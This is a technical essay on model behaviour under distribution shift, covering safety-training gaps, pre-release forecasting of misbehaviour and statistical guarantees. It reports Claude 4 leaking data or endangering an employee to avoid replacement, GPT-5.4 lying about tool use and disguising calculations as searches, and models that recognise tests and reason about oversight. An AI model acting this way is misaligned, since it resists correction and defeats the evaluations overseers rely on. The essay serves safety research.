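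The training objective determines whether the constant guess is safe. In one experiment, a network could name the class of a picture, earning 1 point if right and losing 4 if wrong, or abstain for 0 points. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same one earns an average of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 points, so the best constant choice is to abstain. Networks trained to predict these points abstained more often as the pictures got noisier, while ordinary classifiers, trained only to name the right class, almost never abstained.

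Falling back on a constant guess could do more harm in a medical system. If 1% of the patients in its training data had a disease, the system might report a risk of about 1% for every scan it couldn't interpret. A clinic that relied on this figure would send all of those patients home, and the figure would look too ordinary to arouse suspicion.

### Why both results can hold

The two-input layer can also illustrate how confidence grows. If the unfamiliar input is (0, 100) instead of (0, 1), the output is 10.5, far beyond either familiar value. The input's direction determines what share of the signal gets through, and its length scales the result. Kang and colleagues mostly made pictures stranger without making their pixel values much larger, for instance by rotating a digit, which leaves its pixels as bright as before. Hein and colleagues kept the direction fixed and scaled the input up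 without limit.

Most modern networks also contain normalisation layers, which remove much of the effect of length. Layer normalisation subtracts the average from a list of numbers and divides the result by the standard deviation. Multiplying (1, 3) by 100 gives (100, 300), but layer normalisation turns both lists into (−1, 1).

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that a single layer-norm layer is enough to keep a network's output within a fixed limit, however extreme the input. The proof covers the average output of infinitely wide networks over random starting weights. It also depends on ordinary training, because some weights fit the training data equally well but give outputs with no fixed limit.

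Ziomek and colleagues tested smaller networks on predicting a structural property of proteins, training them only on proteins below a certain surface area. On larger proteins, networks with layer normalisation explained 50% of the variation and those without it explained 31%. On proteins like those in the training data, the figures were about 60% and 58%. They caution that a bounded prediction need not be correct, since the true values may keep rising.

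Kang and colleagues found a similar drift towards a constant guess in small image classifiers trained with and without normalisation layers, although one might expect normalisation to undo the drift by scaling the shrunken signal back up.

A language model's logits are unlikely to grow without limit, because its layers repeatedly normalise their inputs and users can only choose tokens from a fixed vocabulary, each with a fixed embedding. The model can still be overconfident, because even limited logits can differ enough to make one option almost certain.

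### What language models fall back on

Language models are trained in two stages, so they could fall back on something learned in either. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to answer questions. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the model had answered it badly before fine-tuning. They hypothesised that fine-tuning on such questions cannot teach the model each answer, so it teaches a blind guess that suits them all.

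In one experiment with multiple-choice questions, the training answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C, while the answers to familiar ones were spread evenly across A, B, C and D. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions approached an even split between B and C. When all the training answers were spread evenly, the predictions approached an even split among all four letters.

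A second experiment used trivia questions. A model trained to answer "I don't know" to every unfamiliar question gave that answer more often as new questions became less familiar. When the same number of "I don't know" answers were assigned to random training questions instead, the model gave that answer about equally often for familiar and unfamiliar questions.

The same thing happened with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its answers. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so guessing among four options scores −1.75 on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, but abstained when doing so scored 0. Developers can therefore influence what a model does when it lacks knowledge. However, these tests used one fairly old model, and the new questions had the same form as the fine-tuning questions.

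More recently, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied hidden states in Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 1 to about 70 billion parameters (*Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*). They measured the share of the last hidden state's squared length that came from the largest 10% of its numbers. For example, the largest number in (3, 1, 1, 1) contributes 9 of the squared length of 12, or 75%, while each number in (2, 2, 2, 2) contributes 25%. The share rose when maths problems were harder, questions had more wrong options, the context was longer, or the context contradicted what the model had learned.

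An input can be hard but familiar, such as a long multiplication in which every step is routine. To study familiarity more directly, Jin and colleagues trained a small transformer on invented facts and rules. Its hidden states first became more concentrated, then spread out again for patterns it had mastered, but they remained more concentrated for combinations of rules outside its training data.

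This effect differs from the shrinking signals in image classifiers, because halving every number in a hidden state leaves the share unchanged. It is also clear only across whole datasets and would be too noisy to be a reliable warning sign for a single prompt.

### Exact and fitted components

Rocha and colleagues propose a rule for where a model's predictions will fail. A component is exact if it computes the true relationship, as a formula for distance does, and fitted if it approximates a relationship from examples. A prediction can stay accurate far from the training data if exact components handle whatever is unfamiliar about the input, but it is liable to fail if a fitted component has to.

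One experiment used the function 1/r², where r is the distance from a central point. One ensemble of networks calculated r exactly from a point's coordinates and learned only how the answer depends on r. At angles absent from the training data, its error was 0.046, about the same as the 0.049 on familiar points. At unfamiliar distances, its error was 4.88, about twice the 2.42 of an ordinary ensemble that worked from the raw coordinates. Calculating r exactly helped only at unfamiliar angles, because the answer at a new distance still depended on the relationship the networks had learned.

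The ordinary ensemble also gave a false impression of certainty. At unfamiliar distances, the disagreement between its members was only 9% as large as their error. They all extrapolated along similar straight lines, so they gave similar wrong answers.

Another test used the wave sin(x² + y²). The training points lay between 1 and 2.2 units from the centre, and the test points lay up to 4 units away. Because the wave repeats, 56.3% of these distant points fell on a part of the cycle that the training data had covered. An ensemble of six networks had an error of 4.43 on those points and 4.21 on the others, although the true values stay between −1 and 1. A program that searched for a formula found the right one, and its error on the repeated points was about 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error.

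On average, the repeated points were further from the training data than the other distant points. A detector based on distance would therefore have flagged the repeated points more strongly, even though they were the ones whose answers followed from the formula and the training data.

The search succeeded because the researchers had included sine among the functions it could use. Without sine, it returned a wrong formula. The designers also supplied the exact distance calculation in the first test. An exact component therefore helps only if someone has chosen the right one or the system can discover it.

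The rule is harder to apply to a language model because researchers rarely know which relationship an answer requires or which parts of the network compute it. It is more useful for agents with tools. If an agent uses a calculator to work out a refund, the multiplication is exact for any amount, but the model's fitted weights still determine which numbers it enters. Researchers also can't use the rule to predict how far from the training data a good approximation will remain accurate enough.

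### What can be unfamiliar about an input

A single measure of an input's distance from the training data is a poor guide to how a model will respond, because models respond differently to different kinds of unfamiliar input. In *Speculations on (near) Out-Of-Distribution (OOD) regimes*, Maxime Riché sorts such inputs by what is unfamiliar about them and guesses how a model will respond.

| What is unfamiliar | Example | Riché's guess |
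|---|---|---|
| The input contains no information that the model can use | An unreadable scan | The model behaves more like its baseline |
| A feature has an extreme value | A protein far larger than any in the training data | The model continues as it did at the edge of its training data |
| Familiar features appear in a new combination | A camel in the snow | The model mixes the closest familiar behaviours |
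| The input resembles pretraining data but not fine-tuning data | An agent's task after safety training on chat alone | The model falls back on what it learned in pretraining |

Riché adds that people can find inputs that disrupt all of these patterns, either by adversarial search or by going to much greater extremes. The adversarial pictures of digits are an example.

The guess about missing information has the best support, from both the image classifiers and Llama 2. Inputs with missing information can still be hard to recognise in advance. Speckles on a photograph remove information for a person, but the age-estimating networks apparently treated them as evidence of old age.

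The evidence on extreme values comes from small networks that take numbers as inputs. Networks without normalisation usually continue the slope at the edge of the training data, so their output keeps changing. The output levels off in networks with normalisation, which is closer to Riché's guess. Neither result transfers easily to a language model, because a very large sum of money in a prompt is a string of familiar digits, which the model may process as a new combination rather than an extreme value.

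New combinations are risky because the training data may not show which feature matters. Xu and colleagues give the example of a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts. Suppose the other training pictures all show cows on grass. A classifier could fit the training pictures perfectly by looking for a hump, looking for sand, or giving half a point for each. For a cow on sand, the three rules give "camel" scores of 0, 1 and 0.5.

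The third rule mixes familiar behaviours, as Riché expects, but nothing in the pictures favours it over the other two. Checking each feature separately would also miss the problem, because cows and sand are both familiar. The small transformer in Jin and colleagues' experiment showed an internal sign when a combination was new, but that sign doesn't indicate which answer a model will give.

### The gap between pretraining and safety training

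Safety training covers a much narrower range of text than pretraining, so a request can be familiar enough from pretraining for a model to carry it out competently but unlike anything in its safety training.

Anthropic attributes some of Claude 4's harmful behaviour to this gap. In one test, the model works as a company's email agent and discovers that the company may replace it. It can prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. Anthropic's researchers considered whether the safety training had taught the wrong behaviour, whether other training had generalised badly, or whether the safety training had gaps. In a May 2026 post on Anthropic's alignment blog, they conclude that gaps were largely responsible. The vast majority of Claude 4's safety data was ordinary chat without tool use. This was enough for chat, but the model reverted to tendencies from pretraining when it acted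 as an agent.

Gaps in the subjects that safety training covers may also matter. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) took three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters whose safety training others had removed. They retrained the models on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, then tested them on three other sets of harmful requests. Some categories of harm each made up less than 5% of the training prompts.

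| Training method | Harmful responses, rare categories | Harmful responses, common categories |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in random order | 29.7% | 16.5% |
| Pairs from easy to hard, in stages | 7.5% | 4.4% |

Whether they were trained in stages or on randomly ordered data, the models gave harmful responses about 1.7 or 1.8 times as often in the rare categories as in the common ones. Some of that difference may be because the rare categories are harder, since the researchers didn't vary how often each category appeared. But models trained in stages were safer in the rare categories than models trained on the same data in random order were in the common ones. So the number of examples in a category isn't enough to predict how safely a model will respond there.

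Safety training can also carry over to a setting it doesn't include. *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), another project from Anthropic's alignment blog, added a stage of training on a specification of how the model should behave. Fine-tuning on simple single-turn conversations then improved the model's behaviour in the email-agent test, which involves long contexts and tools. An operator therefore can't tell where safety training will fail just by listing the formats missing from its data.

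Developers could also try to make a model's fallback behaviour safer. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) cites recent evidence that models retain their safety better during later fine-tuning if their pretraining included safety data than if they received it only after pretraining. The same approach might help with unfamiliar inputs if these also make a model revert to its pretraining, but that would need a separate test because those results concern changes to the weights.

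## Forecasting behaviour on new inputs from behaviour on known ones

Models usually do worse on unfamiliar inputs, but the size of the drop can follow a regular pattern. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, mainly image classifiers, and tested them on two sets of pictures, one from the same source as the training data and one from a different source. When they plotted each model's accuracy on the second set against its accuracy on the first, the points often fell almost exactly on a straight line.

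### Accuracy on the line

For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, the line explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a later collection made to imitate it. Simple statistical methods and large neural networks fell on the same line. Training a model for longer, or on more pictures, moved it along the line but not off it. A line fit nearly as well for models tested on satellite images taken several years after their training images.

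The points form a straight line only after both accuracies go through Φ⁻¹, the inverse normal function that appeared in the bound on weight changes:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy)

The table shows an invented case with a = −0.5 and b = 1.

| Accuracy on familiar data | Φ⁻¹ of that accuracy | After subtracting 0.5 | Accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −0.5 | 31% |
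| 84% | 1 | 0.5 | 69% |
| 98% | 2 | 1.5 | 93% |

To make a forecast, a developer tests a few existing models on the new data and fits a and b, the parameters that relate accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on the new data. The developer can then predict a new model's accuracy on the new data from its accuracy on familiar data alone. Older theory gave only bounds on the difference between the two accuracies, and these were usually too wide to be useful.

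The developer still needs correct answers for some of the new data, and these can be expensive. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that when accuracy follows a line, agreement (the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer) follows roughly the same line. Measuring agreement doesn't require correct answers, so a developer can fit a and b to agreement and use them to predict accuracy.

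### Where the line fails

Miller and colleagues also found cases where no single line related accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on new data. In one task, models had to spot tumours in tissue images from several hospitals. Among models that were 95% accurate on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs did not remove the variation. For wildlife photographs, models first trained on a large general collection of images followed a different line from models trained from scratch. A line fitted to older models may therefore give wrong forecasts after a developer changes the training method.

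The models that do best on familiar data can even do worst on new data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that wrong labels in the training data, combined with many irrelevant features, can cause this.

A more recent counterexample comes from classifiers trained on text from several sources. If one hospital's notes mention drug abuse far more often than another's, a classifier can score well by recognising the hospital's style, until the rates change. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on data in which the outcome was about four times as common in one source as in the other, then varied that ratio in the test data and finally reversed it. They measured each classifier's accuracy on the group of examples it handled worst. This accuracy on familiar data did not predict the corresponding accuracy on the reversed data.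 The size of the shift in the ratio predicted it much better, explaining between 86% and 97% of the variation in three datasets.

The comparison puts the line at a slight disadvantage. Miller and colleagues compared models of very different quality, while Tan and colleagues looked at five training runs that differed only in their random seed. Models that similar differ little in performance, which makes a line hard to see. The result still matters because people often have to choose between similar models. Using the size of the shift instead requires some knowledge of how often the outcome occurs in each source after deployment.

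A line can also appear when there is nothing to forecast. In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) trained models on Californian census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then tested them on other states and Puerto Rico. When they first used a language model to convert the data into lists of numbers, many of the resulting classifiers gave the same answer for everyone. Such a classifier's accuracy is the share of people for whom that answer is right. If 60% of people in one place and 85% in another earn less than $50,000, every classifier that always answers "less" is plotted at (60%, 85%).

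In one comparison between California and Puerto Rico, 62% of the classifiers collapsed in this way. Their identical points made the straight line fit better, even though the remaining classifiers showed no clear trend. Because most people in Puerto Rico earned less than $50,000, the collapsed classifiers also looked like some of the most accurate. Looking at the predictions would expose this problem immediately, but an automatic check of the line's fit would not.

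### Ten forecasting methods compared

Yu, Li and colleagues (*ODP-Bench*, 2025) compared ten ways of forecasting a model's accuracy on new data without knowing the correct answers. They used 1,444 trained models and 29 test sets, 27 of images and two of text. For each test set, they scored how well the forecasts ranked the models, with 1 for the correct order, 0 for no relationship and −1 for the reverse order.

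One of the better methods uses a confidence threshold. If a model is 90% accurate on familiar data, the method finds the confidence level that 90% of the model's predictions on that data exceed. If 75% of its predictions on new data exceed that level, the forecast accuracy is 75%. Another method uses agreement between models. A third, neighbourhood invariance, alters each picture slightly and measures how often the model's answer stays the same.

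| What changed in the test pictures | Confidence threshold | Agreement | Neighbourhood invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial noise, blur and similar damage (CIFAR-10-C) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| A fresh collection of similar photographs (ImageNet-V2) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| New locations for wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| A new hospital (Camelyon17) | 0.30 | −0.64 | −0.51 |
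| Chest X-rays of ill women only (CheXpert) | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.79 |

Nine of the ten methods scored above 0.7 on the artificially damaged pictures, which earlier studies had used most, but none did on the wildlife photographs. Someone who trusted forecasts from a method with a negative score would tend to choose the worst models.

Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence explains the worst failures. In a collection of celebrity photographs, most blond people in the training data were women, so models learned to associate blond hair with women and confidently misclassified blond men. A model that relied more on this shortcut would be more confident and more often wrong. The methods worked much better on separate categories of a collection without such a strong shortcut.

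They also worked well on pictures with new backgrounds, where nine of the ten scored above 0.7 even though the pictures looked very different. A picture of a dog still shows a dog when the background changes. So how different the inputs look is a poor guide to whether these forecasts will work. It matters more whether features that used to indicate the right answer still do.

### Signals for a single answer

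Users can't tell from a forecast of 80% accuracy which fifth of the answers to distrust. The easiest signal of this to obtain is the model's confidence in each answer, which the model already calculates. As Zhang and colleagues found with tables, confidence can also indicate which answers are likely to stay the same when the input is reworded.

The spread of a model's answers over repeated runs or reworded prompts is the counterpart of a weather ensemble. Measuring it takes more computation, and it doesn't reveal errors that the model makes every time, as with the car wash question. Neighbourhood invariance has the same weakness, which would explain its negative scores in the hospital tests.

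Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried a third kind of signal, based on how the model reached its answer. One of their tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two limits. A sensible algorithm would check whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one, then answer "yes" if both are true. Earlier research had found evidence that language models solve the task this way.

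To find where a model stores one of these intermediate results, researchers run it on two questions and copy part of the hidden state from one run into the other. If h₁ and h₂ are the hidden states and P picks out the candidate directions, the altered state is

h = (h₁ − Ph₁) + Ph₂

For example, suppose the first item costs $6 and the second costs $9, and both questions give limits of $3 and $8. The first answer should be "yes". If P picks out only whether the price is below the upper limit, copying that part of the hidden state from the second question should turn the "yes" into "no". A search procedure adjusts P until such swaps change the answers as the algorithm predicts. The part of the hidden state that P picks out is then a causal feature, because changing it changes the answer.

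The next step is to predict whether the model's answer to a new question is right. Huang and colleagues' best method, counterfactual simulation, copies the feature from the new question into several questions that the model has already answered correctly. The model's answer to the new question implies a value for the feature, and the algorithm uses that value to predict what the model should now answer in each case. The more often these predictions come true, the more likely the new answer is to be right. The method doesn't need the correct answer to the new question, but it assumes that a model solving the task in its usual way will usually get it right.

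Huang and colleagues tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks, changing each in two ways. They chose changes that made the model less accurate but did not alter what the question required. Each score below is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For confidence, the table gives the best of four versions.

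| Task | Change from the familiar questions | Confidence | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the price within the limits? | A different currency | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Which name appears only once? | Chinese names instead of American ones | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Which country is the city in? | Different example cities in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | An extra option that falsely claims "The correct answer is A" | 0.77 | 0.81 |
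| Refuse to identify a Harry Potter passage | A longer passage | 0.93 | 0.86 |

The other changes were typing errors, rephrased instructions, translated prompts and new option labels. Counterfactual simulation scored best in eight of the ten cases, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. On familiar multiple-choice questions, it did slightly worse than confidence.

The effect of less familiar questions is clearest in the task with cities. When the example cities were all in Vietnam, the model was 89% accurate, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both scored 0.93. When they were all in Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the score for confidence fell to 0.74, but counterfactual simulation still scored 0.93.

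A simpler way to use hidden states is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to separate right answers from wrong ones. On familiar price questions, a probe on the last word of the prompt scored 0.96, better than counterfactual simulation, but with a new currency it scored only 0.63. It had presumably learned signs of error specific to the familiar questions, so its high score on them was weak evidence that it would work elsewhere.

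Counterfactual simulation requires someone to already know roughly how the model solves the task. For the exam questions, Huang and colleagues knew only how the model selects an option, which may be why the advantage over confidence was small. Nobody has identified a comparable algorithm for how a model decides whether to send a company's confidential email to a journalist. The method also needs access to the hidden states and several extra runs per question.

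### Simulating a deployment before it happens

OpenAI has tested a method that needs no theory of how the model works. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, use real conversations with an older model to forecast how often a new one will misbehave:

1. Take a random sample of users' messages to the old model, along with the conversation before each message.
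2. Delete everything after that message and have the new model write the next response.
3. Use another model to grade the responses for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of bad responses is the forecast.
4. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracks 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content, invented facts and lies about tool use. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. After the release, but before seeing the real rates, they revised those forecasts with an improved simulation.

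The first question was whether the simulation could predict if each kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. The baseline was an existing OpenAI test of prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Among rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the right direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the OpenAI test.

Those percentages represent 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13. Three of the existing test's six misses concerned extremist content, for which it had found no failures in any model and so predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the existing test in 7. With the smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the existing test in 16. The simulation is probably better, but the percentages make the difference look larger and more certain than it is.

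Williams and colleagues also compared predicted and actual rates across 60 combinations of model release and type of misbehaviour, and found a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Even a crude forecast will correlate well on this test, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would stay the same.

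The study's main statistical test, which measures how probable each forecast made the real counts, gives a similar result. The simulation beat the assumption of no change for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but it was not better on average (p = 0.66). It did better in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. This difference is partly inevitable, because a forecast of no change does well when rates change little. However, nobody knows beforehand which rates will change little.

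The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The method's best success is its forecast for lying about tools, because the rate more than tripled and no one could have learned that from the previous release. Its worst failure is calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted a sharp fall, but the rate rose to 21 times the forecast.

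### Where the forecasting errors come from

A forecast can be wrong because users' conversations with the new model differ from their conversations with the old one. It can also be wrong because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use, such as the way tools respond. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations after release. For any kind of misbehaviour,

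forecast / actual rate = (rate on old conversations / rate on new conversations) × (rate on new conversations / actual rate)

The rates on old and new conversations both come from the simulation, so the first factor isolates the change in conversations. The second factor isolates the effect of the artificial environment, because the model and the conversations are the same as in real use.

The two errors can partly cancel. Suppose the actual rate is 40, and the simulation gives 20 on old conversations and 10 on new ones. The forecast from old conversations is too low by a factor of two, but the simulated environment alone would make it too low by a factor of four.

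The environment caused most of the largest errors for GPT-5.4. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that processed simulated responses differently from real ones. They have since fixed it, but whether the fix improves forecasts won't be known until the next release.

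This is encouraging for ordinary chat, because it suggests that conversations changed fairly little between releases. The same may not be true when a release adds an important new ability, because users will then make requests that don't appear in the old conversations.

The sample also limits which failures the method can find. If a disastrous response occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has only about a 10% chance of including one. The same grader produces both the forecast and the final rate, so any kind of misbehaviour it fails to detect will be missing from both, and the forecast will still look accurate.

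Outside researchers can use a weaker version of the method. Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts made from recent private data. Old public conversations are therefore still useful, at least for forecasting ordinary chat with OpenAI's models.

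### When a model recognises a test

A forecast can also fail because the model recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If the model behaves differently when an input looks like a test, the test and the real use it is supposed to represent belong to different regimes, even if the task is identical.

To measure GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested, Williams and colleagues gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested and for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how others oversee or grade its work. The table compares real conversations with tests for scheming and for cheating on tasks.

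| Sign of awareness | Real conversations | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy classifies the transcript as a test | 5.4% | At least 98.9% |
| The model's reasoning mentions being tested | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% |
| The model's reasoning includes metagaming | 0.12% | 62% to 76% |

The separate copy often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Many of its mistakes on real conversations involved homework or users who were informally testing the model. The copy's near-perfect score shows that the model can recognise a test when asked, but not that it thinks about whether it is being tested when no one asks.

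The simulated conversations came much closer to real use, with all three rates within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones. In that comparison, however, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. In an actual forecast, a different model would have written the earlier responses, and the new model might detect the change of style.

A model may recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. But automatic monitors that read GPT-5.2's reasoning judged that thoughts about being tested affected its decisions more often in the tests for scheming and cheating than in the simulated conversations.

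If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, a forecast based on test results could be far off. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 90% of test cases, its measured rate will be 0.1%. If it suspects one in only 5% of real conversations, its rate there will be 0.95%, almost ten times as high. Running more of the same tests would make the 0.1% estimate more precise but no closer to the real rate.

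Realistic tests are hardest to build for agents, whose work depends on files and websites that change. Developers can't run an unreleased model on live systems to see whether it does damage, so Williams and colleagues used a second model to simulate the tools' replies, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They then showed a judge, based on GPT-5.4, one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. At first the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the second model had access to the original session, a copy of the code, past replies from tools and read-only network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the researchers had tuned the simulation against that judge, so a more capable model might still detect the difference.

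## When a safety guarantee still holds after the inputs change

Suppose a developer draws 3,000 test inputs at random from a large collection and the model fails on none of them. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 0.1%. The developer can therefore state with 95% confidence that the model fails on at most 0.1% of inputs like those in the collection. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, use the same exact calculation to plan how many examples a guarantee needs.

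Now suppose the model always fails in one regime, requests that mix two languages, and never fails elsewhere. These requests make up 0.05% of the collection, so the chance that none of the 3,000 tests includes one is 0.9995³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.22. If none does, the model passes every test, and the 0.1% limit is correct for the collection, where the true failure rate is 0.05%. But if 5% of real users' requests mix two languages, the model will fail 5% of the time, 50 times the limit.

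### How far a failure rate can rise

Let p(x) be the share of test inputs that are x, q(x) the share in use, and f(x) the probability that the model fails on x. The failure rate is Σ p(x)f(x) in testing and Σ q(x)f(x) in use. If no input is more than B times as common in use as in testing, then q(x) ≤ B × p(x) for every x, so

failure rate in use ≤ B × failure rate in testing

In the example, mixed-language requests became 100 times as common, so B is at least 100 and the limit of 0.1% rises to at least 10%. With B = 100, the developer would have needed a limit of 0.001% in testing to promise 0.1% in use, and that takes about 300,000 tests without a failure.

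The rule assumes that f(x) stays the same, so it covers covariate shift but not a change in the right answers. The original limit also assumes independent tests. If the 3,000 tests were 300 questions, each worded ten ways, and all ten wordings always passed or failed together, the limit would be 1%.

B is rarely known, and it may be infinite. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) notes that no finite B exists if a system in use reaches situations that the tests could not have included. B can also be infinite when every input is possible both in testing and in use. For example, take two bell curves of equal width, with the second centred one standard deviation above the first. At x standard deviations above the first centre, the ratio of the second curve to the first is exp(x − ½). This is about 12 at x = 3 and 90 at x = 5, and it grows without limit as x increases.

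Another rule uses addition instead of multiplication. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, proves that the false alarm rate rises by at most the total variation distance between the old and new documents. The same argument applies to failure rates. If the other requests in the example keep their relative shares, the distance is 4.95%, so the limit is 5.05%, much closer to the true 5% than the multiplied limit. Multiplying gives a tighter limit when many inputs change a little. If half of the inputs become twice as common and the rest disappear, B is 2 and the distance is 50%, so multiplying gives a limit of 0.2% and adding gives 50.1%.

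A small sample of real use can't establish the distance without further assumptions about which documents might occur. Even a tiny measured distance may not be reassuring if the worst failures matter most. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives an example. Suppose the severity of an agent's failures follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so that one run in a million exceeds 13.8. In use, the severity of two runs per million rises by 23.8. Two standard measures of the distance between the distributions (KL divergence and Wasserstein distance) are then below 0.0001, but the level that one run in a million exceeds has risen to at least 23.8.

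### Reweighting when only the mix changes

A developer who knows how the mix of inputs has changed can correct for it by weighting each test result by q(x)/p(x). In the example, each mixed-language test would count 100 times and every other test about 0.95 times. The corrected failure rate is right on average. But if the 3,000 tests happened to include no mixed-language requests, there are none to reweight, so the estimate is still zero.

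Reweighting also makes a sample less informative, because a few results dominate it. A common rule of thumb divides the number of tests by the average squared weight, which is 5.9 here, so the 3,000 tests are about as informative as 500 unweighted ones. This is a large reduction, but much smaller than dividing by B would give. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that the reliability of a reweighted guarantee depends on how much the weights vary, not just on the largest one.

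Conformal prediction returns a set of candidate answers and guarantees that the set contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It uses calibration examples, whose right answers are known, to choose the cut-off for including an answer. *KMM-CP* (2026) sets out the conditions for the version that reweights these examples when the inputs change. Every kind of input that occurs in use must also be possible in calibration, and the relationship between inputs and answers must stay the same. The guarantee is exact only if the weights are known.

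For language models, the main obstacle is estimating the weights, which measure how much more common each prompt has become. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, argue that nobody can do this reliably because the space of possible prompts is too large. The guarantee can also hold without being useful. The method treats the new prompt as one more example with the worst possible score. If 99 calibration examples each have weight 1 and the new prompt has weight w, the new prompt's share of the total weight is w/(99 + w). Once w exceeds about 5.2, that share exceeds 5%, and the method can meet a 95% guarantee only by including every possible answer in its set.

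Lin and colleagues convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then train a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones and use its output to compute the weights. They also replace the new prompt's own weight, by default with the largest weight among the calibration examples. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, this gave more reliable coverage than ordinary conformal prediction. The method works only to the extent that the embeddings capture what makes a question hard for the model.

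Priye and colleagues tested classifiers that sorted requests to an assistant by what the user wanted. The classifiers acted only when their confidence was high enough for at least 90% of those classifications to be right. Requests that fitted none of the categories made up 6.25% of the original data. When the researchers raised this share to 30%, only 75.3% of the classifications acted on were right. They also simulated a change in the right answers by turning some of the confident, correct classifications into errors.

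| Change | Repair | Right when the system acts | Requests acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| More requests that fit no category | Reweighting with the true ratios | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| More requests that fit no category | Reweighting with estimated ratios | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| Right answers change (5% severity) | Fresh labelled examples | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| Right answers change (10% severity) | Fresh labelled examples | No guarantee possible | 0% |

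Reweighting with estimated ratios preserved more of the service but missed the 90% target. It can't correct for a change in the right answers, because the weights only compare old inputs with new ones. If a tax threshold changes but the questions don't, every weight is 1 and the estimate stays the same. Only newly checked answers can reveal the problem.

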